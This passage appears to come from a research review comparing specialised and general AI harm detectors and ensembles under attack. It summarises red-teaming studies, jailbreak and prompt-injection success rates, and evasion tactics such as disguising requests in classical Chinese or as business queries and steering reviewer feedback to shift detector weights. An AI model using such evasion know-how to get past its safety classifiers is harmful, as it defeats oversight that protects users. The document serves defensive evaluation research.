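Harm categories usually don't provide this protection. A harmless message and one that involves only self-harm differ in a single category, so d is 1 and the system can't tolerate any errors. If an attacker suppresses the self-harm label, the remaining labels are the same as those of a harmless message. But if three detectors each judge self-harm separately, d rises to 3, and the aggregator can correct one wrong answer, as a majority vote would.

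### Learning how much to trust each detector

An operator can also learn from experience which detectors to trust. In *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Nvidia proposed doing this with three general detectors. Two are versions of Llama Guard that differ only in whether they learned to call borderline examples unsafe (the "defensive" version) or safe (the "permissive" version). The third is a larger model with 43 billion parameters.

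The best detector depends on the policy and the traffic. On Aegis's own test set, the defensive detector had an F1 of 0.85 and the permissive one 0.76. On OpenAI's dataset, the permissive detector did better, with 0.77 against 0.68. Aegis therefore uses feedback from human reviewers to adjust each detector's influence over time.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. After each message, the aggregator incurs a loss that depends on how well the detector it chose performed. Its regret after T messages is

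regret = (aggregator's total loss) − (total loss of the best single detector).

With K detectors, the expected regret after T messages grows no faster than √(T log K), even in the worst case. For three detectors, ignoring a constant factor, this bound is about 10 after 100 messages and 105 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per message falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. In the long run, the aggregator does almost as well, on average, as if the operator had used the best detector from the start.

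This guarantee is reassuring if an attacker has found a way past one detector, because the aggregator can learn to rely on another. But it only compares the aggregator with its own detectors, so if all three miss the same disguised request, the regret is zero. Detectors that share a base model and nearly all their training could easily miss the same request.

The guarantee also depends on the feedback. A missed attack can't affect the weights unless a reviewer finds it, and losses are averaged over all traffic, so a few serious misses among thousands of harmless messages can have little effect on the average. An attacker who knows how the weights adjust could try to influence the traffic that reviewers see, so that the weights shift toward the permissive detector. Kang and Li's comparison doesn't test this because it includes only individual Aegis detectors, not the weighted combination.

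*AID* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) instead learns weights that depend on the content, using labelled examples from the area where the system will run. It ranked unsafe content above safe content more often than the best single detector did, by 7 to 21 percentage points, with a median of 12. The gain was largest on tasks that mixed several kinds of unsafe content, as we would expect when each detector covers only some of them. But weights that depend on the content give an attacker another way to evade detection, because changing the message can also change how much each detector counts. Fixed weights avoid this, but an attacker who knows them can concentrate on the detectors that count most.

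Alotaibi and Ahmed cite Aegis, R2-Guard and *DualBreach*, a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, as examples of work that combines several guardrails. The methods they list include boosting, which trains each new component to correct the errors of earlier ones. Their objection to untested assumptions of independence applies to these systems too, because an aggregator cannot recover a warning that none of the detectors gave.

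### When the attack targets the aggregator

An attacker gains least from knowing the rule when the aggregator takes the highest score, because there are no weights or links between categories to exploit. The attacker still has to get every score below the threshold. This can be possible, as He and colleagues showed by fooling three image detectors at once, each of which could have rejected the image on its own.

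Attacks designed around an aggregator are rarely tested, but Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one against a perturbation vote. The vote combines one model's responses to four garbled copies of a prompt rather than scores for different harms. Garbling is meant to break carefully optimised attacks, and the vote blocked every attempt that used a fixed string of gibberish.

The adaptive attacker searched for prompts that worked across the garbled copies. The vote still helped on Vicuna, the weakly protected model, where these prompts succeeded 60% of the time with the vote and 74% without it. On Llama-2, which has stronger safety training, they succeeded 53% of the time with the vote and 42% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it is also plausible that garbling disrupts the model's own refusals. The model may then comply with most of the copies, so the majority rule returns a harmful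 answer that the model would otherwise have refused.

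## Narrow and broad detectors compared under attack

An aggregator depends on the scores it receives from the specialised detectors, so their robustness limits that of the whole system. One advantage of a narrow detector is that the operator can make it very strict, because most harmless messages have nothing to do with its subject. If 1% of harmless messages are about chemistry, a detector for chemical weapons could wrongly block a fifth of those and still have an overall false-alarm rate of only 0.2%, as long as it blocked no other harmless messages.

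This advantage shrinks when a system must cover every harm, because its detectors' false alarms add up. The operator could make the weapons detector strict and the profanity detector lenient, but a general detector with a separate threshold for each label allows the same choice.

### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early test of a narrow detector in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution" that sets out permitted topics, such as listing common medications, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They had a language model generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses.

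The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered only CBRN weapons, and about 183 actively took part. To earn the full bounty of $15,000, a participant had to get answers to ten questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six.

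The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The researchers later improved the method and reduced refusals, but they tested the improved versions differently.

| System | Harms covered | Test | Result under attack | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | Red-teamers, about 4,720 hours | No report answered all ten questions | About 44% |
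| Improved version | CBRN weapons | A sample of the red-teamers' old prompts | Fewer successes than against the prototype | About 1.7% |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons | 5,681 fixed jailbreak attempts | Under 5% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The thousands of hours of attack and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different systems. Cunningham and colleagues' later classifiers are better evidence that a narrow detector can be both robust and usable, because they refused very little and red-teamers attacked them directly.

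Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to measure what each part of the prototype contributed. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers are low partly because many red-teamers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers, so even an unprotected model gave answers that earned few points.

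It isn't clear how much of this robustness comes from the narrow target. The researchers compared their classifiers with versions of Claude that they had only prompted to do the same job, so the comparison tests the effect of training, not narrowness. Robustness also improved with classifier size and the amount of training data, both of which could be increased for a general detector too.

Protection varied between questions even within one narrow subject. Only four reports showed a successful attack on the hardest of the ten questions, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. False alarms also varied. The improved classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole, so a chemistry student could find a narrow detector much more obstructive than its average false-alarm rate suggests.

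### One forbidden subject

A defence against a single forbidden subject is a good test of whether narrowness alone makes a detector robust. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to stop language models from helping users make a bomb. They counted a response as harmful only if it gave usable detail well beyond what Wikipedia contains, and they judged the responses by hand.

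Despite their safety training, all seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed at least 20% of the time against a hand-written prompt, and GPT-4o failed every time. The researchers then put six detectors around the models. Two were versions of Llama Guard 2, and three came from HarmBench, a benchmark that covers many kinds of harm. The researchers built the sixth by giving GPT-4o a checklist for spotting requests about bombs.

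They scored each detector by finding how strict it would have to be to block every successful attack, then measuring the percentage of harmless requests it would refuse at that setting. This score combines misses and false alarms, and they considered a detector broken if its score was above 5%.

| Detector | Known jailbreaks | Automated rewriting | Hand-written prompt | Prompt injection | Optimised strings |
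|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short prompt | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full prompt | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | Not tested |
| Bomb detector, GPT-4o | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bomb detector withstood four of the five attacks while refusing only about one harmless request in 800. It failed on one of 321 known jailbreaks. An ordinary benchmark would count this as a 0.3% miss rate, but the jailbreak worked consistently, so anyone who had it could bypass the detector repeatedly. The detector also gives only a yes or no, so the operator couldn't lower a threshold to catch the jailbreak.

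Two of the detectors, one narrow and one broad, use GPT-4o, so we can compare them on the same model. The narrow bomb detector resisted the prompt injection that completely broke HarmBench's broad version. But the narrow detector read the user's request as well as the response, reasoned step by step and had special protection against planted instructions. Any of these could explain the difference, and a broad detector could use all of them.

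The attackers knew the detectors' instructions and could read the probabilities behind the outputs, which is more access than most real attackers have. Human testers without that access still found six working attacks on the bomb detector in just over 3,000 attempts, and Wang and colleagues used those attacks to improve it.

### Looking for holes without an attacker

An attack test can reveal weaknesses in a detector, but it can't prove that there are no others. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to get such a proof for three toxic-language detectors they had trained using BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

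Each detector converts a text into a list of d numbers, x, then multiplies them by learned weights w, adds a constant b and turns the total into a score. A higher total always gives a higher score. The researchers took the lists for 10,000 toxic statements and calculated the smallest box that contains them all. If the numbers in position i range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest total anywhere in the box is

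z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If even this total gives a score above the threshold, the detector is certain to flag everything in the box. None of the three detectors passed this test, with either one large box or several smaller ones.

A detector could fail this test and still flag every toxic sentence anyone could write, because most points in such a box may not correspond to any text. The lowest total is always at a corner. If the toxic statements formed a round cluster, the corners would be √d times as far from its centre as the outermost statement, where d is how many numbers represent each text. With only 100 numbers, that's ten times as far. Kezins and colleagues couldn't convert the failing points back into text to check whether any corresponded to real sentences.

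For GPT-2, the box also contained between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless test examples, depending on how the paper defines precision, and a detector that flagged the whole box would have flagged those too. BERT's boxes contained almost no harmless examples, so this overlap doesn't explain its failure.

The researchers also modelled the toxic statements as overlapping clouds, which give less weight to remote corners. By this measure, they could certify 90% coverage for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a much lower threshold, but that would also block more harmless text. So a narrow target didn't ensure full certified coverage, though the study included no broad detector for comparison.

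### Broad detectors on unfamiliar prompts

General detectors can score much higher on published tests than on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, but he wrote 145 himself, often presenting a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best detector overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, and Young suggests it might be a better choice against new attacks.

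But the two sets of prompts aren't comparable. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a detector that rarely blocks anything would score much worse on the new set even if its ability to detect harm were unchanged. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each detector caught in each set. The last two columns are ranges because he doesn't report how the detectors did on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

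| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
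| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard became much worse at catching harmful prompts, detecting about 90% of those in the public set but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it did not become noticeably worse at catching harm. It was already missing nearly 80% of the harmful prompts in the public set.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy held steady, but at only about 50%. Young reports that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so it apparently gave no clear verdict on nearly 38% of them. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. An operator who blocked every unclear response would catch far more harm than the accuracy figure suggests, but would also raise more false alarms.

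Young suspects that some detectors saw the public prompts during training, though he can't prove it. His own prompts may also be harder to judge. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database. That could be an ordinary question or the start of a fraud, and a detector can't tell which from one message. The detectors' average error rate on the business prompts was 96.8%, but there were only 28 such prompts.

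The prompts were also fixed, even in the new set. A real attacker could have kept rewriting the ones that Qwen3Guard caught.

Young also did not test a specialised detector. A fraud detector trained on business correspondence might have recognised more of his business prompts, but it might also have failed in the same way if the problem was their professional tone rather than the type of harm.

Operators of general detectors face both problems in practice. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a detector that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, deployed in March 2026 after training it on about 200,000 examples in two languages. Over the next three months, the company's researchers collected threats that got past it and chose six to study. Three were new ways to disguise a request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese. The other three were harms that the detector hadn't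 covered, such as promoting gambling.

Splitting would help more with the second group, because a developer could add a gambling detector without changing the others. But a new disguise can hide any kind of harm, so the developer of a split system might have to retrain every specialised detector instead of one general detector.

### Learning harms separately or together

Mo and colleagues' experiments with RouteGuard suggest that some harms are better learned separately, but they did not test the detectors under attack. Research on images has addressed the question more directly. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued that a model trained on several tasks together is harder to fool than one trained on a single task.

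Their argument starts with an attacker who wants to disrupt all the tasks at once. For each task, there is a direction in which a small change to the image does the most damage. If the tasks are unrelated, these directions point different ways and partly cancel out. When every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, their formula for the vulnerability of a model with M tasks reduces to

vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

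With ten unrelated tasks, vulnerability is about 32% of its value for one task. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, it is about 74%, and with a correlation of 1, adding tasks has no benefit. Correlated errors similarly reduce the effective number of judges in a group.

The formula measures average damage across all the tasks, but most people attacking a harm detector don't care about the average. Someone who wants malware only needs to suppress the cyberattack label. Mao and colleagues also tested attacks on one task at a time, using 11 tasks such as estimating depth and outlining objects. They trained 110 models, each with a main task and one helper task. In 90 of them, the main task was more robust than in a model trained on that task alone, and the average relative improvement across all 110 was 10.23%.

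The effect of learning a second task varied a lot between pairs of tasks. Learning to outline objects made one kind of depth estimation 59% better under attack, while learning about shading made another kind 17% worse. Models with a typical improvement still performed badly under attack. In a test on street scenes, a strong attack reduced a single-task model's score for outlining objects from 48.6 to 10.2. The score of a model that had also learned to reconstruct the image fell from 49.6 to 11.2.

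Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the work on a larger scale and disagreed. They confirmed the benefit when they limited the total size of the change to an image. When they instead limited the change to each pixel, as Mao and colleagues had, extra tasks stopped helping reliably once the limit exceeded 4 on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. Mao and colleagues had stopped at that limit when they tested one task at a time, but they had gone up to 16 when they tested all tasks at once and still found a benefit. With two larger types of model, 80% of the multitask versions were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

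In the 20 task pairs for which the researchers print full results, adding a second task reduced vulnerability in 11 and increased it in nine. The effect depended on which tasks they combined, not how many. In their theory, the most that a new task can increase a model's vulnerability depends on how easy it is to attack that task and the weakest existing one. For harm detectors, this would mean that adding a poorly learned harm to a general detector could weaken its protection against the others, although none of these studies tested text.

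Ghamizi and colleagues also found a remedy that worked against an ordinary attack but not against a stronger one that adjusted itself as it ran. They changed how much each task counted during training so that no single task dominated. For one pair of tasks, the ordinary attack increased the error by 5.7 times its original size with the old weights and by 1.3 times with the new ones. Under the stronger attack, the increase was 17.2 times with the old weights and 18.3 times with the new ones.

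*GAT* (2023) later still found a use for helper tasks, combining carefully chosen ones with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. On chest X-rays, this raised a measure of accuracy under attack from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 83%. Together, the image studies give little reason to expect that joint learning will always help or always hurt.

They also involve a different kind of attack. The attacker makes tiny changes to pixels and leaves the subject of the picture alone, whereas someone attacking a text detector can rewrite the whole request. A shared model might handle rewritten requests better, because it can learn what a disguise looks like from examples of every harm. But it might instead let a single disguise work for every harm.

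### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether specialised detectors are harder to defeat, researchers would have to build a split system and a general detector from the same base model and the same training data. Otherwise, one system might do better only because it was trained on better examples. Both systems should also use the same amount of computation per message, including the router and aggregator. For example, five specialised detectors of 0.6 billion parameters each, like RouteGuard's, would be compared with a general model of 3 billion parameters, or a smaller one if the split system's router uses part of the budget.

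The researchers would then set the thresholds so that each assembled system blocks the same share of the same harmless traffic. Otherwise, a stricter system could look like a better one, as may have happened in Young's tests. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 58% of harmful prompts and the larger 8B version caught 22%, which Young presents as evidence that smaller models can do better. But the 1B version was right about 64% of harmless prompts, compared with 97% for the 8B version. Attackers can also try to get harmless content blocked, as Shi and colleagues did with altered photos, and a full comparison would measure that separately.

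They would also report results for each harm, because an average can hide a serious gap. Attackers who know how each system works should get the same number of queries or hours against each, and should be free to target any part, including the router.

The studies closest to this each leave out something important.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Specialised and general detectors trained on the same text | An attacker; equal false-alarm rates |
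| Kang and Li | R2-Guard and other ways of combining detectors, under attack | Equal false-alarm rates; an attacker who works on the real system directly |
| Kang and colleagues | Five general detectors under attack in eight areas | Specialised detectors |
| Wang and colleagues | A bomb detector and five broader ones, under attack | Other harms; equal training and computation |
| Sharma and colleagues | A model with and without CBRN classifiers | A general detector; a usable refusal rate in the red-teamed version |
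| Cunningham and colleagues | Four CBRN systems under human attack | A general detector; other harms |
| Young | Ten general detectors on fixed prompts | Specialised detectors; an adaptive attacker; equal false-alarm rates |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Combinations of seven safeguards under adaptive attack | Detectors divided by harm type; equal false-alarm rates |
| He and colleagues | Specialist image networks and a single network, with full knowledge of both | Text; equal computation |

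Mo and colleagues' work would be the easiest to extend because they have already trained both kinds of detector on the same data. Attacking their group of five all-harm detectors as well would show whether any advantage comes from specialisation or just from having five detectors.

The main obstacle is probably the number of attack attempts required. To have a good chance of telling a 20% attack success rate from a 10% one, researchers need about 200 independent attempts against each system. Testing each of GuardZoo's 15 harm types separately would take about 3,000 attempts per system. Automated attackers could manage that, but they may miss what a skilled person would find. Anthropic's human red-teamers produced only 113 reports in an estimated 4,720 hours.
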